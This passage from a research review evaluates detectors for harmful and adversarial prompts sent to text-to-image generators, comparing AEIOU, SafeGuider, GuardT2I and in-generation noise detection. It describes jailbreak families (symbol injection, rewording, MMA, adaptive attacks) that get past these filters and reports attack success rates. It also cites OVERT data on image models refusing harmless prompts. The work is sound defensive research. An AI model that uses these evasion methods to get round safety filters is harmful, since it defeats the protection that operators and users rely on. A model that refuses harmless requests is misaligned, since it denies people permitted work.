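They can't capture only that, however. Wang and colleagues took 100 explicit prompts and, without changing the words, gradually weakened the part of the encoder's hidden states that lay along AEIOU's directions. The number of unsafe images fell, while the pictures still matched the rest of the prompt fairly well. In a separate test, deleting the tokens that AEIOU scored as most harmful reduced the number of unsafe images from 87 to 5. Deleting explicit words would be expected to do that, so the first experiment is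 better evidence that the directions affect what the generator draws. Neither experiment used adversarial prompts.

When AEIOU used the heads of only one layer, it was more accurate with the middle layers of both CLIP encoders than with the early or final ones. In T5, the later layers did better. The CLIP results are consistent with the theory that the encoder gradually mixes harmful content with everything else. But Wang and colleagues didn't fit the same kind of direction to the final embedding. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much AEIOU gains from reading separate heads and how much from having labelled examples of the prompts it will be given.

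### The end-of-sequence embedding

SafeGuider, from Qi and colleagues, uses the end-of-sequence embedding from CLIP's last layer. Before building it, they examined image descriptions from the public Conceptual Captions dataset, vocabulary substitution prompts from the META dataset, and symbol injection prompts from MMA.

They measured the differences between these groups with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of prompts within each group with the similarity of prompts from different groups. If both groups follow the same distribution, a pair from different groups is on average as similar as a pair from the same group, and the MMD is zero. The MMD rises as the groups become less alike. For example, if the average similarity is 0.6 among benign prompts, 0.5 among attacks, and 0.3 between a benign prompt and an attack, the squared MMD is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.5.

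| Groups compared | MMD |
|---|---|
| Benign and vocabulary substitution | 0.496 |
| Benign and symbol injection | 0.993 |
| Vocabulary substitution and symbol injection | 1.000 |

By this measure, symbol-injection prompts differ from benign prompts about twice as much as readable rewordings do. This makes sense because rewordings use ordinary vocabulary and grammar, while injected strings don't resemble the captions people write. Symbol-injection prompts also differ from rewordings as much as they do from benign prompts. Adversarial prompts therefore don't share a single region of the embedding space, and a detector trained on one family may be poor at detecting the other.

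The MMD values are hard to interpret beyond this ranking. They depend on the similarity measure, which Qi and colleagues don't specify. The paper also doesn't report the MMD between two benign collections, which would show how much of the gap comes from using different datasets. The value of 0.993 doesn't show that CLIP recognises the harmful meaning of the strings, because harmless gibberish might be just as far from ordinary captions.

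SafeGuider passes the 768 numbers of the embedding through a three-layer neural network, which returns a safety score between 0 and 1. A prompt counts as unsafe if it scores 0.5 or lower. Qi and colleagues assembled 9,275 benign prompts, 8,585 vocabulary substitution prompts and 2,000 symbol injection prompts, and trained the network on about 80% of them. If SafeGuider flags a prompt, it searches for words to remove until the embedding counts as safe but still resembles the original, rather than refusing the request. The detection results below cover only the scoring stage.

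Outside the datasets used for training, these shares of harmful prompts got past the detector:

| Test set | Attack family | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual | Vocabulary substitution | 5.48% |
| I2P, other subjects | Vocabulary substitution | 1.40% |
| SneakyPrompt | Vocabulary substitution | 2.78% |
| P4D | Symbol injection | 0.46% |
| Ring-A-Bell, sexual | Symbol injection | 0.01% |
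| Ring-A-Bell, other subjects | Symbol injection | 0.01% |

The 0.01% must mean that no prompt got through. Other detectors' results on the two Ring-A-Bell sets fit totals of 243 and 220 prompts, so one miss would give at least 0.4%. On P4D, SafeGuider apparently missed one prompt out of 218.

These results follow the same pattern as the MMD values, with more misses for readable rewordings than for odd strings. False alarms were rare, at 0.15% on COCO captions and 0.70% on Conceptual Captions. The 0.70% may be slightly too low, because that test used about 9,000 captions, a size that suggests it included some from the training set.

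SafeGuider also worked with other generators. With it in place, the attack success rate on the sexual I2P prompts was 5.37% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 6.44% for Flux.1, for which the researchers retrained the detector on T5 embeddings. But Qi and colleagues always trained it on both attack families, so their results don't show whether it can recognise a new kind of attack. They would have had to leave one family out of training to test that. Wang and colleagues left out all adversarial prompts when they trained AEIOU.

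### Different groups, overlapping prompts

Wang and colleagues found overlap in CLIP's final embedding, while Qi and colleagues found clusters there. They examined nearly the same numbers, since CLIP's summary embedding is a projection of the end-of-sequence embedding. Both findings can be right, because two groups can differ clearly overall even when many of their members overlap.

Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for benign and harmful prompts. The distance between the two averages then determines how well it can tell individual prompts apart:

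| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4.5 | 0.999 | 99% |

At a distance of one standard deviation, a few thousand prompts are more than enough to show that the groups differ, but a filter based on this difference would miss 91% of harmful prompts if it were allowed to block only 1% of benign ones. AEIOU's results correspond to a distance of about 4.5 standard deviations. An MMD of 0.496 can't be placed in this table because it describes whole groups and doesn't give the error rate for individual prompts.

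Two-dimensional maps can hide a real separation between groups of prompts or exaggerate one. Wang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which shows the directions in which the prompts vary most. Those may reflect subject or style more than harm, so two groups can overlap on the map and still separate along one of the hundreds of directions it leaves out. Qi and colleagues also used principal component analysis, along with t-SNE and UMAP, two methods that place similar prompts close together and can exaggerate the gaps between clusters. Their data was also easier to separate, because the MMA strings look nothing like a caption, whereas the map by Wang and colleagues included thousands of I2P prompts, many of which read like ordinary requests for art.

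SafeGuider's error rates are better evidence than either set of maps. Its detector uses only the final embedding, yet it missed at most 5.5% of the harmful prompts in any test set and rarely flagged benign captions. The final embedding therefore contains enough information to separate most of these harmful prompts from benign ones, and the overlap that Wang and colleagues saw doesn't show that CLIP has lost that information.

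The difference may still be easier to find in individual attention heads. AEIOU needs only one linear direction per head, and its performance levels off at about 500 training prompts, whereas SafeGuider uses a non-linear network and nearly 16,000 prompts. But this comparison is loose, because the teams used different test prompts and Qi and colleagues didn't try training SafeGuider on fewer prompts.

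### Translating the embedding back into words

A detector can also check whether the encoder's representation of a prompt agrees with its words. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GuardT2I*, train a language model to translate the text encoder's embedding back into a sentence. They took 10 million captions from a large public collection, computed the embedding e of each one, and trained the model to reproduce the caption's words y₁, y₂ and so on:

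$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, e)$$

The captions were unfiltered, so the model also learned to describe sex and violence. It needed no labels and no adversarial prompts.

A benign caption should come through this translation almost unchanged, as "A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat" did. The translator receives only the prompt's embedding, so if an injected string has an embedding with a sexual meaning, the translation is a clumsy but openly sexual sentence. GuardT2I then searches the translation for 25 forbidden words and uses a separate language model to measure how similar the translation is to the original prompt. In the researchers' examples, the similarity was between 0.90 and 1.00 for benign prompts and at most 0.10 for injected strings.

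The similarity check measures how closely a prompt matches its translation, not whether the prompt is harmful, so it should work best on symbol injection, where the words and the embedding differ most. A harmful prompt in plain words matches its translation, so only the word list can catch it. A fluent euphemism might be translated into the same euphemism and pass both checks.

| Test set | AUROC | Benign prompts flagged when GuardT2I catches 95% of harmful ones |
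|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.999 | 0.4% |
| MMA | 0.989 | 6.6% |
| P4D | 0.984 | 41.7% |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.979 | 6.5% |
| I2P, sexual | 0.931 | 25.5% |
| I2P, all subjects | 0.926 | 35.0% |

The readable I2P prompts have the lowest AUROC, as one would expect. P4D has a high AUROC, but catching 95% of its prompts means flagging nearly 42% of benign prompts, so a minority of P4D prompts must be hard for GuardT2I to distinguish from benign ones. The average AUROC over the six sets is 0.968. The paper's text gives 0.984, which is the result for P4D.

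Nearly all of this performance comes from comparing the translation with the prompt. On four of the test sets, the average AUROC was 0.946 for the similarity check alone, 0.597 for the word list alone, and 0.956 for both together. The mismatch is also easy to explain to a moderator, who can read the translation. But Yang, Gao and colleagues found that rare terminology sometimes caused false alarms, presumably because the translator couldn't reproduce it. GuardT2I also missed a prompt for a fake news picture of Donald Trump, and the researchers suggest adding his name to the word list.

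Three other teams later tested GuardT2I. Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.916. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, measured 0.872 on plain harmful prompts and 0.969 on a mostly adversarial set. These scores are somewhat below the original results, but GuardT2I still ranked prompts usefully. Its decisions at a fixed threshold were much less consistent. In tests by Qi and colleagues, it blocked 73% of Conceptual Captions and 48% of COCO captions. In tests by Yang, Shi and colleagues, its accuracy on plain prompts was only 51.7%, apparently because it let nearly all of them through.

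The low accuracy may result from how the team turned GuardT2I's output into a decision. GuardT2I scored 52% on SneakyPrompt and 54% on sexual I2P prompts, close to the 53% that the original paper reports for the word list alone on both. If the similarity check played no part in the decision, the AUROC is the fairer figure. This would not explain the false alarms that Qi and colleagues measured, which suggest that an operator would have to set the similarity threshold separately for each kind of prompt the service receives.

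### The noise predicted during generation

The generator's noise prediction at each step is also a guess at the finished picture. If ε_t is the predicted noise in the latent z_t, and ᾱ_t is a known number that says how much of the picture remains at that step, the estimated final latent is

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Early estimates are vague, but the prompt already influences them. Liu, Zhang and Long gave Stable Diffusion a prompt for a girl covered with blood in a bathroom. After the first step, they switched to a prompt for a dog on grass, but the final picture still contained blood. This is only one example, but it shows that the first steps can determine part of the content while the latent still looks like noise.

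In-Generation Detection, by Yang, Shi and colleagues, runs Stable Diffusion 1.5 up to step 5 of 50 and passes the predicted noise directly to a five-layer neural network, which stops generation if it classifies the prompt as harmful. They trained the network on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 COCO captions, without any machine-generated attacks.

The researchers base their use of noise on an experiment with sexual prompts from I2P and versions of them altered by Ring-A-Bell. The original and altered prompts formed separate groups on a t-SNE map of the prompt embeddings, but overlapped on a map of the predicted noise. They conclude that the attack changes the wording and the embedding but still leads the generator towards the same kind of picture. A detector that has learned the noise of plain harmful prompts should then recognise adversarial ones too.

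This is one attack on one subject, with no numerical measure of the overlap. The map also contains no benign prompts. If predicted noise carried hardly any information about the prompt, all prompts would overlap, including the harmless ones. Other maps in the paper make this unlikely, because the noise for prompts about nudity was mostly separate from the noise for prompts about bicycles. The detector's results provide a more direct test:

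| Harmful prompts | Accuracy | AUROC | Benign prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, seven subjects | 91.0% | 0.955 | 26.1% |
| Mostly adversarial, sexual | 93.9% | 0.981 | 7.4% |
| Average | 92.5% | 0.968 | 16.8% |

The two rows cover different subjects, so comparing them doesn't show that adversarial prompts are easier to detect than plain ones. The second row allows a better comparison because it also includes the 200 unaltered I2P prompts that the researchers used to create the attacks. Accuracy was 94.3% on the unaltered prompts and between 93.0% and 94.8% on the five attacks. Altering the prompts barely affected detection, as the Ring-A-Bell experiment suggested.

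Some of those 200 prompts may also have been in the training set. Yang, Shi and colleagues say that they are distinct from the plain prompts in the first row, but not that they are distinct from the 200 sexual prompts used for training. An overlap could explain why accuracy on the sexual prompts in the first row was lower, at 89.5%. It would also make the results for the attacks made from the 200 prompts look better than they should.

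Accuracy on plain prompts fell from 91.0% at step 5 to 80.8% at step 15, then rose to 90.3% at step 50. This dip is also puzzling, because one would expect detection to improve as the picture takes shape, and the researchers don't explain it. Combining the noise from many steps gave an AUROC of 0.998, but required the generator to finish first. A three-layer network had a higher AUROC than the five-layer one, 0.965 against 0.955, although its accuracy was only 50%. It ranked the prompts better but had a badly placed threshold, so the published detector is probably not the best one possible for this signal.

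### Whether waiting for the generator helps

Yang, Shi and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts evade embedding-based detectors because the attack moves their embeddings away from those of plain harmful prompts. Their results for GuardT2I don't fit this well. GuardT2I takes the embedding as input, yet its AUROC was higher on the mostly adversarial set (0.969) than on the plain one (0.872). The attacks moved the embeddings, but not necessarily towards those of benign prompts. The MMD values are consistent with this, since symbol injection prompts are very far from benign captions. A detector that only recognises prompts close to known harmful examples could miss adversarial prompts, but one that flags differences from benign prompts, or a mismatch between words and meaning, could detect them more easily than plain harmful prompts.

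No study has tested AEIOU, SafeGuider and In-Generation Detection on the same prompts, but AEIOU and In-Generation Detection can be roughly compared because each was tested against GuardT2I. Wang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.999 for AEIOU and 0.916 for GuardT2I. Yang, Shi and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.968 for In-Generation Detection and 0.920 for GuardT2I. Both teams used COCO captions as benign prompts and relied heavily on I2P. The attention heads therefore seem to give a clearer signal than the predicted noise, at least when the attacker hasn't adapted to either detector.

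Detectors that read the text encoding also reach a decision much sooner than In-Generation Detection, which first has to run a tenth of the denoising steps. AEIOU needs 0.64 milliseconds per prompt on top of the text encoding. GuardT2I took 59 milliseconds in its developers' test and 352 in the one by Wang and colleagues. Yang, Gao and colleagues measured 17.8 seconds for one picture with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which would mean a delay of about 1.8 seconds for In-Generation Detection. The check adds almost no computation to a harmless request, because generation continues afterward. Stopping a harmful request at that point saves nine tenths of the work needed to check a finished picture.

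Another drawback of predicted noise is that it looks different in every generator. Yang, Shi and colleagues got similar results with three versions of Stable Diffusion, but these are closely related. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, point out that a service with several models would have to train and maintain a separate detector for each. Their system instead uses a simple linear formula to turn the latent into a small, rough picture. Each generator needs its own formula, which can be learned from as few as 100 examples, but all of them share one image classifier. Across nine generators, they report an F1 score more than 30% better than existing methods. The formula also cut the time needed to turn latents into pictures from 8.1 seconds to 0.2. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids decoding by training a small network to estimate harm from ẑ₀.

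The best reason to run detection during generation is that the picture also depends on the seed, which AEIOU, SafeGuider and GuardT2I ignore. In-Generation Detection could take the seed into account, but its developers trained it to flag all I2P prompts, including those that lead to harmless pictures. Liu, Zhang and Long account for the seed better by labelling each example according to the generated picture. Their detector, Wukong, uses the generator's cross-attention layers to find regions of the early latent that match words such as "sexual". They report that it is about as accurate as filters that check the finished picture.

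## Does the separation hold outside the datasets that show it?

AEIOU and SafeGuider make very few errors on the prompts their developers tested. But in those tests, the harmful and benign prompts usually come from different sources and differ in style as well as content. A detector that recognised only a prompt's source would score nearly as well as one that recognised harm. It would fail on a public service, where harmful and benign requests come from the same kinds of users and often look alike.

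### Photo captions against prompt collections

In most of these tests, the benign prompts are photo captions:

| System | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AEIOU | COCO captions without sensitive words | Lexica, 4chan, LAION-COCO, a set of 200 sexual and bloody prompts, five attack programs |
| SafeGuider | Conceptual Captions, COCO | META, I2P, several attack programs |
| Disciplined Diffusion | COCO | I2P, SneakyPrompt, NSFW-56k |

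*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, still follows this design. Its training set has 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 COCO captions, and its main test set has 647 of each.

The benign and harmful examples that Qi and colleagues give differ clearly in style. A benign one describes a lady flying a kite in a park. A readable harmful one ends with "digital illustration by ruan jia on artstation", which names an artist and an art-sharing website. People often add such phrases to improve a generated picture. The phrases have nothing to do with harm, but they hardly ever occur in photo captions, so a detector can use them to tell the two groups apart.

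Other ways of collecting harmful prompts also leave recognisable patterns. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* describes a set made from templates, each a fixed sentence with a gap for one of 30 unsafe phrases. A detector trained on a few of these prompts can recognise the rest from the words around the gap.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured one aspect of style, perplexity, while building T2I-RiskyPrompt. Perplexity describes how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text with n tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

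$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between 100 equally likely tokens. I2P prompts had a perplexity of 2,587, and four other public sets of risky prompts ranged from 1,891 to 3,143. The T2I-RiskyPrompt prompts, which GPT-4o had rewritten as clear prose, had a perplexity of 86. The researchers give no figure for COCO captions, but these are short, plain sentences, so their perplexity is probably much closer to 86 than to 2,587. If so, perplexity alone might separate I2P from COCO fairly well, although it doesn't measure harm.

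Most tests therefore cover only two of the four possible combinations of style and content:

| | Photo-caption style | Prompt-site style |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | Usually included | Rarely included |
| **Harmful** | Rarely included | Usually included |

Tests usually include adversarial prompts written in the style of prompt-sharing sites and benign prompts written in other styles. A detector that flagged everything in prompt-site style would classify all of these correctly, but it would also flag benign prompts in that style and miss adversarial prompts in any other.

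Wang, Chen and colleagues also left captions with sensitive words out of AEIOU's benign set, so a word-list filter using the same words would have a false positive rate of zero on it. AEIOU's rate of 0.85% therefore gives little idea of how often it would flag a harmless prompt about a marble nude or a toy gun. The researchers drew their training and test prompts at random from one pool. When they left all the attacks out of training to test whether AEIOU could recognise new ones, the benign prompts still came from the same filtered captions.

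The I2P results are another reason for suspicion. AEIOU flagged 96.5% of the milder I2P prompts and 98.6% of the more harmful ones, yet in two other teams' tests only 32% and 39% of the pictures from I2P prompts were risky or inappropriate. AEIOU may be detecting disturbing subjects that the generator often doesn't produce, or just the style of prompts from Lexica. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it counts every I2P prompt as harmful.

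Style is unlikely to explain all of the separation, however. AEIOU also flagged 99.8% of the harmful prompts from LAION-COCO, a dataset of web pictures with machine-written captions in the style of COCO. These prompts combine harmful content with caption style, which is rarely tested. But they are mostly sexual, and the benign captions contained no sensitive words, so AEIOU could have told the two apart by explicit vocabulary alone.

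### Better controls

The most direct control is to take harmful and harmless prompts from the same source. For AEIOU, one could collect harmless prompts from Lexica, generate several pictures from each to check that it is harmless, and measure how many the detector flags. A rate near 0.85% would be good evidence that the detector recognises harm, whereas at 40% it would be relying heavily on style.

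Matched pairs control for more than a shared source does, because the two halves also share most of their words. But matching doesn't guarantee a hard test. When Maljkovic and colleagues tested HyPE on three sets of pairs, its false alarm rate was 2% on two of them and 44% on the third. Pairs also matter in training. Latent Guard lost most of its ability to recognise disguised prompts when its developers removed the safe examples from training. If a language model writes only the harmless half of each pair, its style may still distinguish the two halves. Having the same model rewrite both would reduce this risk.

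Harmful requests that combine two concepts, each acceptable alone, need a different kind of control. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* tests such pairs alongside control prompts that contain only one of the two concepts. A detector that reacts to either concept alone will flag the controls, so learning a list of suspicious words isn't enough to do well.

Benign prompts that contain alarming words test whether a detector relies on vocabulary. A detector should also be tested on harmful and benign prompts from sources not used in training, to show whether it can still separate the two. SafeGuider partly meets this standard, because it made few errors on benign prompts and attacks from unfamiliar sources. But all the benign prompts were image captions, so the test didn't include harmless requests written in the style of a prompt-sharing site.

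### Unfamiliar prompts and language models

Researchers have tried several of these controls on language models. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal states to tell harmful requests from benign ones. Its main probe uses the last layer's representation of a prompt's final token, much as SafeGuider uses CLIP's end-of-sequence embedding.

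They trained each probe on one harmful and one benign dataset. It then classified held-out prompts from the same two datasets, followed by prompts from datasets it had never seen. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, and Dolly contains only harmless ones. These are four of the 14 combinations they tested:

| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught | Dolly prompts flagged |
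|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 7.5% | 11.9% | 9.4% |

The first probe was 99.6% accurate on familiar data but missed about 70% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Larger models didn't solve the problem. Three of the four probes flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones, so a badly placed threshold can't explain these results.

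To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers compared them with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words or short sequences of words. Such a classifier estimates how often each word w occurs in harmful and benign training prompts, then adds up the evidence:

$$\text{score}(p) = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{benign})} + \sum_{w \in p}\log\frac{P(w \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w \mid \text{benign})}$$

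If "artstation" were 1,000 times as common in harmful training prompts as in benign ones, a single use would add about 6.9 to the score, as much as ten words that are each twice as common in harmful prompts. On familiar data, these classifiers had accuracies between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore do well on these datasets without understanding harm, so the probes' high accuracy is weak evidence that they understand it. The probes may still do more than count words.

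The controlled rewrites give stronger evidence. GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes had correctly classified at least 98.6% of the original prompts, but they flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites of two datasets to change their sentence patterns, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless.

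The probes therefore seem to rely heavily on how a request is phrased. But Wang, Wei and colleagues don't report how the probes classified harmful requests that GPT-4o paraphrased in the same way. If the probes still flagged those requests, they would have learned something about harm as well; otherwise, phrasing would explain nearly everything. The probes may also have classified the paraphrases as harmless partly because a language model also wrote the benign training prompts in this experiment.

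Alarming words also caused false positives. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection that uses such words in questions like how to kill a Python process. Using an earlier layer or a different type of classifier didn't fix the problem.

When the researchers asked the language models directly whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly in 96.5% to 100% of cases. The models thus contained useful information that the probes failed to extract. However, this test used only the original datasets, so it doesn't show whether the models would also recognize the harmless rewrites as harmless.

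How far these findings apply to image generators is uncertain. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested only English datasets and decoder-only language models, which process text from left to right. CLIP's text encoder also works from left to right, and the detectors built on it use similar classifiers, so they could easily learn shortcuts too. But image prompts are descriptions, not instructions, so the shortcuts would be different, such as artists' names or the plain style of a caption.

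Detectors for image generators have also done better so far on harmful prompts from new sources. SafeGuider missed at most 5.5% of the prompts in any unfamiliar set, far fewer than these probes did. AEIOU's directions must capture more than style, because weakening them reduced the number of unsafe pictures. Detectors for image generators still need the same controls, but they may not fail them as badly.

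### Harmless prompts that image generators refuse

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, built a test of 4,600 hard benign prompts for text-to-image models, in nine categories including privacy, copyright, violence and sexual content. For seven categories, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned harmless but suspicious-looking chatbot questions into image descriptions. For violence and discrimination, where the existing questions were too mild or too odd, it wrote new prompts.

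Gemini also removed prompts that it judged harmful. People then checked 100 prompts per category and found that, in every category, more than 92% of those Gemini had accepted were harmless. Another model, Chameleon-7B, responded to each remaining prompt eight times, and the researchers kept the prompts that it refused often enough. Finally, Gemini rewrote a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts as harmful ones, and 1,785 of these remained after filtering.

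The table shows how often four models refused the 1,800 harmless prompts and their harmful counterparts. DALL-E 3 appears twice because its website and its programming interface (API) behaved differently. The researchers tested only 100 prompts per category on the website.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 38.7 |
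| DALL-E 3, website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 24.6 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 19.5 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 18.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with safety checker | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |

Systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Much of the difference between them may therefore come from how strict they are, as if each operator had chosen a different threshold. But strictness doesn't explain why the DALL-E 3 API refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro did.

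Stable Diffusion's safety checker refused few prompts, whether harmful or harmless, partly because its concept list is mainly sexual. Even for sexual content, it refused only 16.5% of the harmful prompts and 7.5% of the harmless ones. Imagen 3 refused all the harmful sexual prompts, but also 68% of the harmless ones.

In the category of illegal activities, the DALL-E 3 website refused 74.0% of the harmless prompts and 67.0% of the harmful ones. For FLUX1.1 Pro, the figures were 72.5% and 58.4%. In one pair, a prompt for a video-game scene about drug smuggling was refused, while its realistic counterpart passed. A filter that reacts mainly to words can easily refuse the harmless prompt and pass the harmful one, because the harmless prompt may name the crime more directly.

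Ordinary users wouldn't encounter refusals this often, since Cheng and colleagues selected prompts that another model tended to refuse. Some of the refusals may also have been correct. Three vision-language models, deciding by majority vote, labeled an average of 5.4% to 10.8% of the pictures from harmless prompts as harmful, depending on the system. For copyright, the rate reached 24.5%, and operators may disagree about what counts as fair use.

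Even so, OVERT shows that we can learn little from a low false alarm rate on photo captions. Testing AEIOU and SafeGuider on it next would be useful, especially because the same language model generated both its harmless prompts and their harmful counterparts.

### Other kinds of harm

A detector can also work well for one kind of harm and poorly for another. AEIOU flagged 99.6% of sexual prompts in I2P but 93.4% of those about illegal activities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found much larger differences in T2I-RiskyPrompt, where they tested five filters and five attack strategies.

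The dataset began with 12,251 prompts from existing datasets, web pictures and GPT-4o, all of which GPT-4o rewrote in a consistent style. After near-duplicates were removed, the remaining prompts were used to generate pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Those that didn't produce the intended risky content were discarded, which left 6,432. The labels are more reliable than those of I2P because people had checked that each prompt could produce a risky picture.

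The researchers then tested the filters with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced at least one risky picture in two attempts:

| Category | No filter | Text classifier | Classifier for sexual images | Q16, a broader image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6 | 1.3 | 17.2 | 83.4 |
| Bloody content | 67.6 | 26.1 | 67.0 | 18.0 |
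| Drug crimes | 74.1 | 2.8 | 72.6 | 24.7 |
| Company logos | 73.7 | 62.7 | 73.7 | 72.0 |
| Political figures | 91.4 | 30.7 | 91.2 | 75.7 |

The text classifier blocked nearly all successful prompts for pornography but few of those for logos. The two image classifiers had almost opposite strengths. A single detection rate for harmful prompts therefore depends on the mix of categories in the test. Most sets of adversarial prompts are sexual, so good results on them may not carry over to violence, and are even less likely to carry over to logos or political figures.

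The difference between generators also depends on the category of content. Only 20.8% of the prompts for explicit pornography succeeded with PixArt-alpha, compared with 97.6% with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For terrifying content, 94.6% succeeded with PixArt-alpha and 85.2% with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

In the attack tests, two strategies replaced words with invented strings, and three used a language model to reword the request. All five were more successful against the image filters. The word list was weak against invented strings and the text classifier was weak against rewording, so neither filter's result can be generalized to all adversarial prompts.

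T2I-RiskyPrompt has no benign prompts, so it can't measure false alarms. Adding COCO captions as the benign half would bring back the problem of different sources, since a detector could learn to recognise GPT-4o's style in the risky prompts. A better benign half would be harmless prompts rewritten by GPT-4o with the same instructions. The rewriting also made the risky meaning clearer, which probably makes these prompts easier to detect than prompts written to hide it.

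### How many flags would be correct

Even if AEIOU's error rates held for real requests, many of its flags could be wrong. It caught 98.33% of harmful prompts and flagged 0.85% of benign ones. With π as the share of requests that are harmful, t as the true positive rate and f as the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

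Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests and 1 in 100 is harmful. The detector catches about 983 of the 1,000 harmful requests and flags about 842 of the 99,000 benign ones, so about 54% of its flags are correct. If only 1 in 1,000 is harmful, it catches about 98 harmful requests and flags about 849 benign ones, and only about 10% of its flags are correct. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the false positive rate rose to 5% on real prompts:

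| Harmful share of requests | Correct flags at 0.85% false positives | Correct flags at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 54% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2% |

The first row corresponds to the balanced test sets that many studies use. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' test, about a quarter of the prompts were harmful, and about 97.5% of AEIOU's flags were correct. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on the share of harmful prompts.

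For 90% of flags to be correct when 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.011%, or one benign prompt in 9,000. At that rate, even a test with 25,000 benign prompts would produce only about three false alarms, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

If the service refuses flagged requests or suspends the accounts that sent them, 849 wrong flags for 98 correct ones is a terrible result. It would be acceptable if each flag only triggered a slower check of the finished picture, because the detector would still have cleared about 99% of requests. A flag is also more informative on an account with several recent flags, because the share of harmful requests can be much higher among such accounts.

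### Prompts in ordinary language

In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary, fluent language still gets past current systems, with success rates of up to 74.47%. Such prompts are the hardest to detect by comparison with groups of examples. Their vocabulary, grammar and apparent subject can all be ordinary, so the closest examples may all be benign. The readable rewordings that Qi and colleagues measured were much closer to benign prompts than the symbol-injection prompts were.

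The overlap between harmful and benign prompts limits every detector, however well its developers train it. Let H be the distribution of harmful prompts in the representation that a detector uses, and B the distribution of benign ones. For any rule that flags a region of this representation,

$$\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(H,B)$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If TV were 0.4 for fluent adversarial prompts, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% could catch at most 41% of them. Disciplined Diffusion reduces each prompt to its closeness to harmful and benign examples, which can lower this limit but never raise it.

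The limit may be much higher for the complete encoding that the generator receives. If two prompts reliably lead to different pictures, their encodings must differ somewhere, because the generator has no other information about what to draw apart from the random starting noise. That difference may be too small or too specific to change how close a prompt's encoding is to stored examples. A classifier trained on the generator's pictures might still find it, and a filter that checks the finished picture doesn't need to find it in the prompt.

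## Does the separation survive an attacker who knows the detector?

People who write fluent adversarial prompts may get past a detector without knowing it exists. An attacker who does know about it can look for prompts that it gets wrong, which is called an adaptive attack. AEIOU, HyPE and SafeGuider each report adaptive attacks on their own detectors, and in all three cases more prompts got through than in the tests with older prompt collections.

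### Prompts made to fool something else

The usual collections of adversarial prompts come from attacks on other targets. SneakyPrompt replaces words until a given filter lets the prompt through. Ring-A-Bell and P4D search for prompts that make a generator produce a subject its developers tried to remove. None of these attacks was designed to lower AEIOU's score or to bring a prompt inside HyPE's boundary.

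The MMA prompts are an even weaker test of an embedding-based detector, because MMA is designed to reproduce the embedding of an openly harmful prompt. A high detection rate on them mostly confirms that MMA reproduced those embeddings.

AEIOU missed about 0.1% of the released MMA prompts, and HyPE missed 7% of the prompts its developers made with MMA. When each detector's developers changed MMA to evade their detector as well, at least 28% of attempts succeeded against AEIOU, and up to 88% of prompts got past HyPE.

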